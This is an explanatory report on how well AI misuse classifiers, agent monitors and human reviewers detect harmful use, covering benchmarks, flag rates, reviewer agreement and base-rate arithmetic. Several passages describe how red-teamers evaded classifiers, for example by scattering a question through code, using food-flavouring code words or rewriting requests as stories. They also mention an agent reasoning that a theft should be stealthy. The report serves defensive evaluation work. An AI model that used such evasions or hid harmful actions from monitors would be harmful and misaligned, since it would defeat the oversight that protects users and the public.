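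Monitors were worse at finding the moment when harm began. On the split-up plans, the best monitor in the main set raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the plan's completion in only about half the harmful transcripts. Most errors were early flags, often on preparations that did no damage themselves. An early flag might still help a reviewer, but a system that stops the agent automatically would also stop some work that never becomes harmful.

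Language models produced most of this benchmark. The harmful plans came from an earlier dataset that people had checked, but a Gemma model wrote the agent's replies and the results of its actions. Claude Opus 5 marked where the harm began in the split-up plans. When different models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they picked exactly the same message in 27. Pramod and colleagues warn against taking the high AUCs as evidence that the monitors are ready to control real traffic.

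*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to observing an outcome. Experts wrote 52 harmful tasks for agents that control a computer, such as turning off its firewall, and a program then checked whether the firewall was off. But the tests ran on an isolated machine, and the check would give the same result if an owner had disabled the firewall for a good reason. The program could confirm only that the agent had finished the task, and the label "harmful" came from the experts who wrote the instructions.

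Four language models that monitored the agents had an average accuracy of 77%. They did worse on these tasks than on 52 ordinary harmful prompts, such as requests for fake news, probably because a prompt tends to state what the user wants in one place. A command that copies photos from one folder to another could be part of a backup or a theft. A monitor detected one such theft when given the agent's reasoning, in which the agent wrote that the transfer should be stealthy, but missed it when given only the commands. Summarising each step and then judging the summaries together improved detection by up to 13%. However, these scores count only harmful tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

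A classifier's score can depend heavily on the test. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 scored 45 out of 100 on one collection of AI answers and 90 on another, measured by F1, which combines sensitivity and precision. Some of the difference may be due to the share of harmful answers in each collection, which affects precision and therefore F1. But the collections also contain different material and rely on different people's or models' judgments of what is harmful, so a single accuracy figure for Llama Guard would mean little.

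None of these scores measures whether a classifier can find people who go on to hurt someone. The attackers in the tests are mostly language models or people paid to play attackers, and a paid tester who asks for a nerve agent recipe does not plan to make one. If the scammer and the staff trainer from the earlier example sent the same request and both conversations were labeled "harmful", a classifier that flagged both would be scored as correct both times.

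### Flag rates on real traffic

Anthropic has published figures for how often its constitutional classifiers intervene in ordinary use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues tested the version with a probe in a shadow deployment, where the system scored real traffic without blocking anything. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second stage, which cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

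The same team's figures suggest that much of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% has causes other than the change in design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's clearer advantages were that it needed far less compute and that attackers found fewer ways around it.

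No one labelled the traffic, so these are flag rates, not false positive rates. They do set an upper limit on false positives, because even if every flag was wrong, the system flagged only about 0.05% of harmless queries. The flag rate can't be used to work out precision. A million queries would produce about 500 flags, which could all come from chemistry students or all from people trying to make a weapon. The figure also doesn't apply to every classifier a company runs. These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, which produces more false positives.

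The flag rate also doesn't measure how much misuse the system missed, so Anthropic tested that separately. It paid red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to look for a method that would get Claude to answer eight questions about such weapons. A language model graded the answers against a checklist, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many points as an answer from a model without safeguards. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the red-teamers found one method that worked on more than five of the questions and none that worked on all eight.

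The red-teaming results are good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but they don't show what share of real misuse it would catch. The red-teamers were looking for one trick that would work on many questions, whereas a real user may need an answer to only one question. The ranking of the newer designs also rests on very few events. The final system had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts and one of its predecessors had two in 226,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

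### Why the scores may not hold in use

A company can choose a threshold that limits false alarms to a set rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simple method for this in July 2026. It starts with n conversations that are known to be harmless. The company picks the most sensitive threshold for which the number of false alarms, k, satisfies

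(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the limit

With 999 harmless conversations and a limit of 1%, up to 9 may set off the alarm. For a limit of 0.05%, the company would need at least 1,999 harmless conversations, and with exactly 1,999, none may set off the alarm.

The false alarm rate then stays within the limit on average, if the conversations used for the calculation are a fair sample of those the classifier will run on. Such a sample is hard to get, because someone has to decide which conversations are harmless and the mix of users changes. A limit on false alarms also doesn't ensure that the classifier catches much misuse. Schirmer and colleagues applied Llama Guard to conversations in which red-teamers had tried to get harmful answers. The labels were ratings of whether each attack had succeeded. False alarms stayed within the limit, but the classifier caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks.

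How strongly a flag indicates misuse depends heavily on the mix of users. In a Google DeepMind study, Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for hacking help. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, but 14.1% of security questions that experts had written or selected and labelled harmless, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax had worked. It flagged 91.4% of short prompts that the experts had labelled as attacks. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 300 when the alternative is an ordinary programmer, but about 6.5 when it is someone with an innocent interest in security.

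The mix of sessions in a test can make a classifier look worse than it does in use. Reflection AI's probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions in its main test, which were about computer security or resembled it. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from real users. Kimi K3, which classified each session as a whole, flagged one of these ordinary sessions.

Real misuse seems to be harder to catch than invented misuse. Alfano and colleagues give separate results for each source of data. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions overall, the probe did as follows:

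| Source of the sessions | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Automated red teaming | 92.1% | 0.2% |
| Deployment data | 72.7% | 1.3% |

The probe missed about 8% of the harmful sessions from red teaming and 27% of those from deployment. More than half of the conversations in its training set came from deployment, so the gap isn't simply due to a lack of such data. One likely reason is that an attacker invented for a test pursues a clear goal throughout, while a real user may reveal only part of a plan or mix it with ordinary work. Testing the probe only on invented attacks would have greatly underestimated how often it misses harmful sessions in deployment.

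Classifiers can also fail on a format they were not trained for. Many guard models were trained on single prompts and short chats, and they perform poorly on long records of an agent's actions. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that one of them, ShieldGemma, caught fewer than 10% of the unsafe records.

Misuse is harder to classify because attackers can change what they write once they know a classifier is screening for it. Red-teamers got past an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers by scattering the pieces of a question through a computer program and asking Claude to put them together. Others had Claude refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that a classifier checking only the answer did not flag it. Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks the answer together with the question. Such disguises can also make the AI less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's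 score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. But the gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the AI's performance less.

Much simpler rewriting can also evade classifiers. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn hacking requests into stories, and used another automated check to make sure the answers were still harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of the plain requests and 20.7% of the stories. The probe they selected for further tests also missed 8.6% of the plain requests, but it missed 42.5% of the stories.

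Reflection AI tested its probe on successful attacks by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Without the probe, 8.27% of all attempts succeeded. With it, 0.56% succeeded and were still unflagged when the AI finished responding. But the attacker had never faced the probe, so it could not learn what set it off. Even so, for 16 of the 88 harmful goals in the test, at least one successful attack went unflagged. A real attacker may need only one success, and can reword a blocked request and try again.

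## Do human reviewers judge intent consistently and correctly?

When a classifier flags a conversation, a human reviewer is supposed to catch its mistakes. People also wrote or checked many of the labels that researchers use to score classifiers. Both practices assume that people are good at telling misuse from harmless use.

Researchers can easily measure whether reviewers agree by giving two people the same conversations and comparing their verdicts. They rarely know what each user intended, so they usually can't measure whether the verdicts are correct. Most published figures therefore measure agreement.

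Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, for instance if both mistake the novelist in the concert-hall example for an attacker. Disagreement is more informative, because if the question has a true answer and only two verdicts are possible, one of them must be wrong about each conversation they dispute. If they dispute 28 of 100 conversations, at least 28 of their 200 verdicts are wrong, so their average error rate is at least 14%.

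### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers who tossed coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each gave the same number of "misuse" verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

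Suppose reviewers A and B read 1,000 conversations, nearly all of them harmless.

| | B: misuse | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misuse | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| A: harmless | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 970 of the 1,000 conversations, or 97%. Each gives a verdict of misuse 2% of the time. By chance, both would say "misuse" in 0.02 × 0.02 of cases and "harmless" in 0.98 × 0.98, for a total of 96.08%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.97 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. Agreement is as high as 97% only because most of the conversations are easy to judge. At least one reviewer sees misuse in 35 conversations, and both see it in just five of those. If each found misuse in half of the conversations, 97% agreement would give a kappa of 0.94.

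Raw agreement can also be high in real data when kappa is low. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people rated medical conversations, and on one measure 97.05% of their scores were identical. Kappa was −0.01, because nearly every conversation got the top score and the groups did not agree on the exceptions. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that annotators' raw agreement on which tweets were scams was above 97%, but scams were rare and hard to label consistently, which lowered kappa.

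A low kappa doesn't always mean that the reviewers are bad at their job. Suppose two reviewers each recognise 90% of misuse and 95% of harmless conversations, and make their mistakes independently. Their skill stays the same in every row of this table:

| Share of conversations that are misuse | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.56 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.13 |

As misuse gets rarer, harmless conversations that one reviewer wrongly calls misuse start to outnumber the real cases. The other reviewer usually doesn't make the same mistake, so kappa falls. A kappa from a test set that is half harmful therefore doesn't apply to a random sample of ordinary chats. Publishing the full table of verdicts is more useful, because it shows how often the reviewers agreed about misuse in particular.

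### How far people agree about harmful text

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) tests something close to what a reviewer does. Annotators read a prompt on its own, wrote one sentence about what the user wanted, and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale. With the scale reduced to safe or harmful, kappa was 0.55, which is conventionally considered moderate agreement.

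The researchers had chosen difficult prompts, so people would probably agree more about everyday ones. But a company's reviewers also get a difficult selection, since classifiers have already filtered out most of the obviously harmless conversations.

The new labels matched the prompts' original labels from WildGuardMix, a collection published in 2024, only 72% of the time. If each prompt has a correct label, the two sets must be wrong at least 14% of the time on average. Most of the mismatches were on adversarial prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards. It is hard to say which labels are better, partly because language models wrote many of the prompts in WildGuardMix, and those prompts have no user whose intent an annotator could judge correctly.

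Annotators can agree much better than this. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a collection of Arabic prompts for testing AI safety, two people labelled the same 500 prompts. They agreed on 91.0% to 94.4% of their decisions, depending on the question, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.89. Both considered 390 of the prompts harmful, so the mix was very different from ordinary traffic. Only one person then labelled each of the remaining 10,254 prompts.

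Agreement was much lower in *DisaBench* (2026), which asked whether AI answers were harmful to disabled people. The average kappa was 0.31, and annotators disputed 143 of 525 answers. A fifth person settled the disputes and called 57 of those answers harmful. The annotators had agreed that about 67 others were harmful, so nearly half of the final "harmful" labels depended on one person's decision. Depending on who settled the disputes, the share of harmful answers could have been from 13% to 40%. A classifier's score on such labels could therefore rise or fall by many points without any change in what it detects.

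Agreement also depends on the subject. *DisaBench*'s annotators agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping and hardly at all about pity, where kappa was 0.09. In the hate speech study, kappa was 0.50 when annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, and averaged 0.67 when they separated violent from non-violent hate. People seem to find violence easier to recognise than tone. That should help reviewers of violent chats, but they must also decide whether the user means what they wrote, which these annotators did not have to do.

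Specialists also disagree. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's answers in conversations about serious mental health problems agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. The conversations involved distress rather than misuse, and the clinicians judged ChatGPT's answers rather than what users were going to do. The raw percentages are also hard to interpret because some agreement happens by chance. At 74% agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.48 if the clinicians approved of half the answers, but only 0.19 if they approved of 80%.

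### Whether people can spot a false explanation

A reviewer often has to decide whether to believe what a user says, such as the man's claim that he is writing a novel. Psychologists can measure how well people do this by asking some volunteers to lie and others to tell the truth.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments with more than 24,000 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of lies but also mistook 39% of true statements for lies. A verdict of "lying" therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.47 ÷ 0.39, or about 1.2, which makes it as weak a signal as the request for a fake bank message was for telling scammers from trainers.

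Most of these judges knew nothing about the speakers and could not check what they said. Blair, Levine and Shaw gave judges relevant background facts in *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (2010), and accuracy rose to about 75%. A reviewer has facts of this kind when a user claims to be in a hacking contest and the log shows which addresses the AI agent attacked. If the reviewer has only the words "it's for my novel", they have almost as little to go on as Bond and DePaulo's judges. Neither study used chat logs, so the exact percentages may not apply, but the studies give little reason to trust a reviewer's impression of someone's honesty.

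### Working conditions at OpenAI

Reviewers at AI companies also have to work quickly. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that must review millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, a former reviewer, felt as though she "read people's diaries for a living".

A shortage of reviewers can quickly lead to long delays. A team of 20 people who each read for six hours a day and spend five minutes on each conversation can review 1,440 a day. If software sends them 2,000 a day, 16,800 conversations will be waiting after 30 days, which is nearly 12 days' work. The team could read the most alarming ones first, but it would have to rely on the software's scores to find them. It could also keep up by spending only 3.6 minutes on each conversation, but reviewers would have less time for the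 earlier messages and account history.

Reviewers can also judge only the conversations that reach them, which depends on what the company looks for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while some users were having conversations that badly affected their mental health, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress. Users can report chats shared with them, and according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated systems and a trained team review these reports. But someone planning a crime is unlikely to share the conversation.

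OpenAI's reviewers may see even less in future. In a post about its dispute with the New York Times over users' chats, OpenAI described plans to encrypt messages so that even the company could not read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks could reach a "small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". This would protect many private conversations, but it could also leave reviewers with little idea of what harmless conversations look like, which they need to know to judge whether a message is unusual.

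### Deference to the machine

A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation already knows that software marked it as suspicious. People tend to follow automated advice even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

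| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group got fewer than half of the X-rays right when the machine's suggestion was wrong. People who review chats may rely on the machine even more, because they have to guess a stranger's plans, while radiologists can see signs of disease in an image.

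Human review is less useful when reviewers defer to the classifier. Suppose a reviewer who reads carefully would clear 80 of every 100 harmless conversations that a classifier has flagged. If she accepts the flag without careful reading in a quarter of cases, she clears only 60. An AI company could measure the flag's effect by showing the same conversations to a second group of reviewers, without telling them which ones the classifier had flagged, and comparing the two groups' verdicts.

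### Expecting guilt

A flag can also change how people look for evidence. In *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room* (2003), Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky had students question people about a staged theft. Students led to expect guilt asked more questions that presumed it and more often judged the suspect guilty. A reviewer reading a flagged log can't question the user, but can search the log for alarming lines and stop after finding enough of them.

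It is reasonable to expect more misuse among flagged conversations than among others, but it is a mistake to count the same evidence twice. If the question about the guards' shifts set off the classifier, a reviewer may find that question worrying and then treat the flag as confirmation. The flag adds little evidence because it was triggered by the same question.

Expectations can lead experts to reverse their own earlier judgements. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in a real case years before. The researchers said that the prints came from the Madrid train bombings case, in which the FBI had mistakenly linked the wrong man to the attack. Three examiners decided that the prints did not match, one could not decide,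 and one kept the original judgement. The sample is very small, but a reviewer who hears that a user is already under suspicion, or that a colleague has cleared the user, could be influenced in the same way.

How often reviewers see misuse may also affect their judgment, and experiments suggest that it can do so in opposite directions. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), people began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare. Reviewers searching a long log for one important line may give up too early, as people did with the pictures. A run of harmless conversations may also make a borderline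 remark seem more threatening than it is.

### Hindsight and unfamiliar language

Once people know that something bad happened, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked volunteers about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who decided beforehand, 24% thought the city should pay. Others learned that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged the city negligent.

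The same effect can distort any attempt to check reviewers' decisions after an attack. The Decoder reported that, before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, chats led about a dozen OpenAI employees to discuss calling the police. Anyone who rereads those chats now already knows about the shooting. For a fairer test, a researcher could mix an attacker's log with similar logs from people who did not carry out an attack, and give them all to reviewers who don't know which is which.

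Reviewers also misread people whose dialect they don't know. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that annotators were significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when the dialect was pointed out to them. The words were the same, so annotators who weren't told had evidently mistaken some ordinary expressions for insults. Even reviewers who are fluent in a language may not understand all its dialects. In 2022, the consultancy BSR reported in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* that Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the posts' dialect.

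Reviewers can also misread professional language. A security tester who writes about "payloads" and "persistence" on a "victim machine" is using the normal terms of the job. Personal experience affects reviewers' judgments too. In *DisaBench*, each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories related to their own disability. Reviewers with similar backgrounds may misread a user in the same way, and their high agreement would hide the mistake.

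### What a person can add

The case for human review is that people can take in the context, apply specialist knowledge and be held accountable for the decision. Experiments on lying give good evidence that context helps. People judge much better when they have facts to compare with a statement, such as the Bugcrowd programme's written rules in the earlier example. But this is mainly a reason to gather more facts, and software can read a long history too. *Paved with True Intents* found that a language model's descriptions of users' intent often differed from people's. However, the model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old, so the result does not show that people still do this better than the best current systems.

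Specialists can recognise a normal laboratory procedure or a standard security test that would alarm anyone else. Their training probably prevents some errors, but the clinicians disagreed with one another and the radiologists deferred to wrong suggestions, so many errors would likely remain. Reviewers also need training in the relevant field, since a psychologist who can tell despair from a threat may not know whether a piece of code is dangerous.

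Accountability has value even if human reviewers are no more accurate than software, because users can ask reviewers for reasons and managers can question their decisions. It may also improve accuracy. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors from relying on an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Reviewers who had to answer for how many cases they close would not have the same reason to be careful.

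An AI company seldom knows which of its reviewers' verdicts were right, so it would have trouble holding reviewers to account for accuracy, and they would have trouble improving. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that people develop reliable intuition only where there are regular patterns to learn and they get feedback on their judgements. A chess player soon finds out that a move was bad, but a reviewer who bans a novelist may hear nothing more about it, or may get an angry appeal that looks much like one from a criminal. After several years, a reviewer will probably be faster and more confident, but not necessarily more accurate.

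## Why can an accurate screen still flag mostly harmless users?

Even excellent classifiers and reviewers will be wrong about most of the people they flag if misuse is rare enough. Harmless users then outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that flagging even a tiny share of the harmless users by mistake produces more false flags than correct ones.

*Who Wrote This?* (2026), an article about software that detects AI-written text, gives an example in which AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays and people wrote the other 9,900. The detector flags 95 of the AI essays and 495 (5%) of the human ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags are correct, a precision of 16%. If AI had written half of the essays, the same detector would have a precision of 95%.

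Many people, including doctors, get this kind of problem wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Doctors often give the test's sensitivity, here 80%, as the answer.

### Bayes' rule

The share of all users who are both dangerous and flagged is the base rate times the sensitivity. The share who are both harmless and flagged is the rest of the users times the false positive rate. Precision is the first of these shares divided by their sum:

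precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to use with odds. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The odds before a flag are the number of dangerous users for each harmless one. For the essays, they are 1 to 99. The detector's likelihood ratio is 95% ÷ 5%, or 19. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 19 to 99 after a flag, which is again a precision of 16%.

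The odds form also shows that for half of a screen's flags to be correct, its likelihood ratio must equal the number of harmless people for each dangerous one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this to the tools US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit a violent crime before trial. If 3% of defendants would be arrested for such a crime, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of its flags to be correct. At 1%, it needs 99. Published studies suggest that current tools reach about 2 to 6.

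Pollanen also proved that recalibrating the scores doesn't help. A tool might report a 60% risk for a group of defendants of whom only 6% turn out to be violent. Its makers can correct the number to 6%, but the tool still can't distinguish the violent defendants in the group from the others.

### A chatbot with 1.2 billion users

Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and that 1 in 100,000 of them, or 12,000 people, is planning serious violence. A classifier flags 90% of these people and only 0.1% of everyone else. ("Harmless" in this example means only that a user isn't planning serious violence.)

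| | Planning violence | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,800 | 1,199,988 | 1,210,788 |
| Not flagged | 1,200 | 1,198,788,012 | 1,198,789,212 |
| Total | 12,000 | 1,199,988,000 | 1,200,000,000 |

The classifier makes about 10,800 correct flags and 1.2 million wrong ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same result. The likelihood ratio is 90% ÷ 0.1%, or 900, and multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99,999 by 900 gives odds of about 1 to 111.

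Overall accuracy is a poor measure when misuse is rare. This classifier is right about 99.9% of users, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999% of them.

The flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a user is planning violence from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112. That may justify reading more of the conversation, but it would be a very weak reason to call the police.

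The flag would be even less precise at predicting attacks. If only one in ten of the people planning violence went through with it, precision would be about 0.09%.

### The unknown base rate

The rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, and nobody knows the true rate. To measure it, a company would have to find out what a representative sample of its users were planning, including users whose logs showed nothing suspicious. The next table keeps the same classifier and changes only the base rate.

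| Users planning violence | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,800,000 | 1,188,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,080,000 | 1,198,800 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 108,000 | 1,199,880 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,800 | 1,199,988 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,080 | 1,199,999 | 0.09% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes, because nearly all users are harmless in every row. The number of correct flags falls tenfold from each row to the next, and at low base rates precision falls almost as fast.

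Catching more of the dangerous users would barely improve precision. If 1 in 100,000 users is dangerous, a classifier that caught all 12,000 of them would still have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise precision to about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only about 1 in 111,000 harmless users. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% is hard to achieve, since Reflection AI's probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions.

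Tests of AI detectors often use base rates far higher than those in practice. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven studies of software for detecting when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no study varied that share. They also tested a simple detector of their own, which had an AUC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct (its precision), or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. If half of the sessions were attacks, its precision would be about 80%.

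The mix of harmless sessions also mattered, as it did in Google DeepMind's tests. With attacks still at 2%, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many harmless sessions resembled attacks.

### Adding a reviewer

Reviewers can remove many of the wrong flags. Suppose they check everyone the classifier flagged, and uphold 80% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. That leaves 8,640 people who are planning violence and about 60,000 who are not, so precision rises from 0.9% to about 13%. An upheld flag multiplies the odds that a flagged user is planning violence by 16, which is the reviewers' likelihood ratio (80% ÷ 5%).

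The 5% has to be the reviewers' error rate on harmless conversations that the classifier has flagged. If a company measured it on a random sample of harmless chats, most would be about homework or recipes, and the reviewers would make few mistakes. Flagged harmless chats are harder to judge because something in them has already misled the classifier and may also mislead a person. If reviewers upheld 30% of the wrong flags, about 360,000 harmless users would remain and precision would be about 2%.

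| | Planning violence | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 10,800 | 1,199,988 | 0.9% |
| After reviewers who uphold 5% of wrong flags | 8,640 | 59,999 | 13% |
| After reviewers who uphold 30% of wrong flags | 8,640 | 359,996 | 2% |

A few shared mistakes are enough to produce the last row. Suppose a quarter of the wrong flags come from conversations that would fool almost anyone, such as a realistic plot for a thriller, and the reviewers uphold all of these. If they uphold 5% of the rest, as before, they uphold about 29% of all wrong flags.

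The classifier's and reviewer's errors are independent if the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a harmless user whom the classifier flagged than any other harmless user. The more their mistakes overlap, the fewer wrong flags the reviewer removes, and a reviewer who makes all the same mistakes as the classifier removes none.

A second reviewer with the same skill and independent errors would raise precision from 13% to about 70%, but would also reject some correct flags, leaving only 6,912 of the original 12,000 dangerous users flagged. If the second reviewer saw the first reviewer's verdict and simply agreed with it, precision would stay at 13%, even though two people had approved each flag. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) warns that lie detector examiners who see earlier examiners' results will probably agree with them more often, but that their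 final decision is likely to be less accurate.

The best way to make the stages more independent is to bring in new information. In the concert-hall example, a reviewer might look through the man's account and find earlier chapters of his novel, which the classifier may not have used.

### Spies, intruders and terrorists

Security experts worked through the same arithmetic long before companies screened chatbot logs. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, studied whether polygraph tests, which record heart rate and other bodily signs during questioning, could find spies among employees of the Energy Department's laboratories. The council imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a test with an accuracy index (AUC) of 0.90, which was better than it expected of real polygraphs.

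| | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Threshold set to avoid false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5% |

With the strict threshold, the test classifies more than 99% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees. It also warned that officials tended to consider people cleared of suspicion once they passed, although passing provided little information.

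The same kind of test can be useful when the police already have suspects. The council calculated results for a somewhat less accurate polygraph, set to catch half of the liars. If half of the suspects tested were guilty, 81% of those flagged would be guilty, compared with 0.4% if the test were given to employees and 1 in 1,000 were guilty. The council found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms per correct one far more than the test's accuracy or threshold did. The exact figures depend on a simplified statistical model that the council said not to take literally, but other realistic models would give results of a similar size.

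Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered software that looks for break-ins to a computer network. He assumed a small site with 1,000,000 log records and two break-ins a day. Each break-in leaves traces in 10 records, so only 1 record in 50,000 is a sign of an intruder. If the software caught all of these records and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 of the rest, 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct.

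Axelsson treated each group of 10 records as one event, so the 1 in 1,000 rate would mean about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. A security officer might have time to check all 102, but Axelsson expected that someone who found so few real break-ins would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. His evidence came from studies of people who run power stations and factories, because nobody had yet done such studies in computer security. He recommended judging false alarms against the number of break-ins a site expects, since even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

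Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued against searching Americans' personal records for patterns that might identify terrorists. They gave the example of a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 of 300 million people. A test that detects 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people would find 297,000 patients, but would also send nearly 3 million healthy people for a biopsy. Terrorists are much rarer. A search for the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 with the same error rate would also flag about 3 million innocent people, or more than 150,000 for each hijacker.

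They also doubted that anyone could build a terrorist screen with such low error rates. Banks can train software on thousands of known cases of credit card fraud every year, but major terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another. This problem is separate from the base rate, and it could also affect screens for violent users, because a company has few logs from confirmed attackers to learn from.

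Jonas and Harper's real example is a list of 1,200 suspects that the owner of the data company Seisint produced after the September 11 attacks. It included five of the 19 hijackers, so more than 99% of the names were wrong. If the search had been run before the attacks, finding that many hijackers in a list of 1,200 people from a whole country would have been remarkable, with a likelihood ratio of about 66,000. But the owner chose the criteria, which included religion and ethnicity, when he already knew who the attackers were and how they had operated. The list is therefore poor evidence of how well such a search would find the next group.

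### Common misuse

Screening works much better for more common kinds of misuse, such as spam and scams. If 1 in 100 accounts sent spam, a screen as accurate as the one in the chatbot example would have a precision of 90%. Jonas and Harper accept that data mining works for some common problems. Pollanen found that the limit was much less severe when courts tried to predict any new arrest, which happens to 20% to 30% of defendants.

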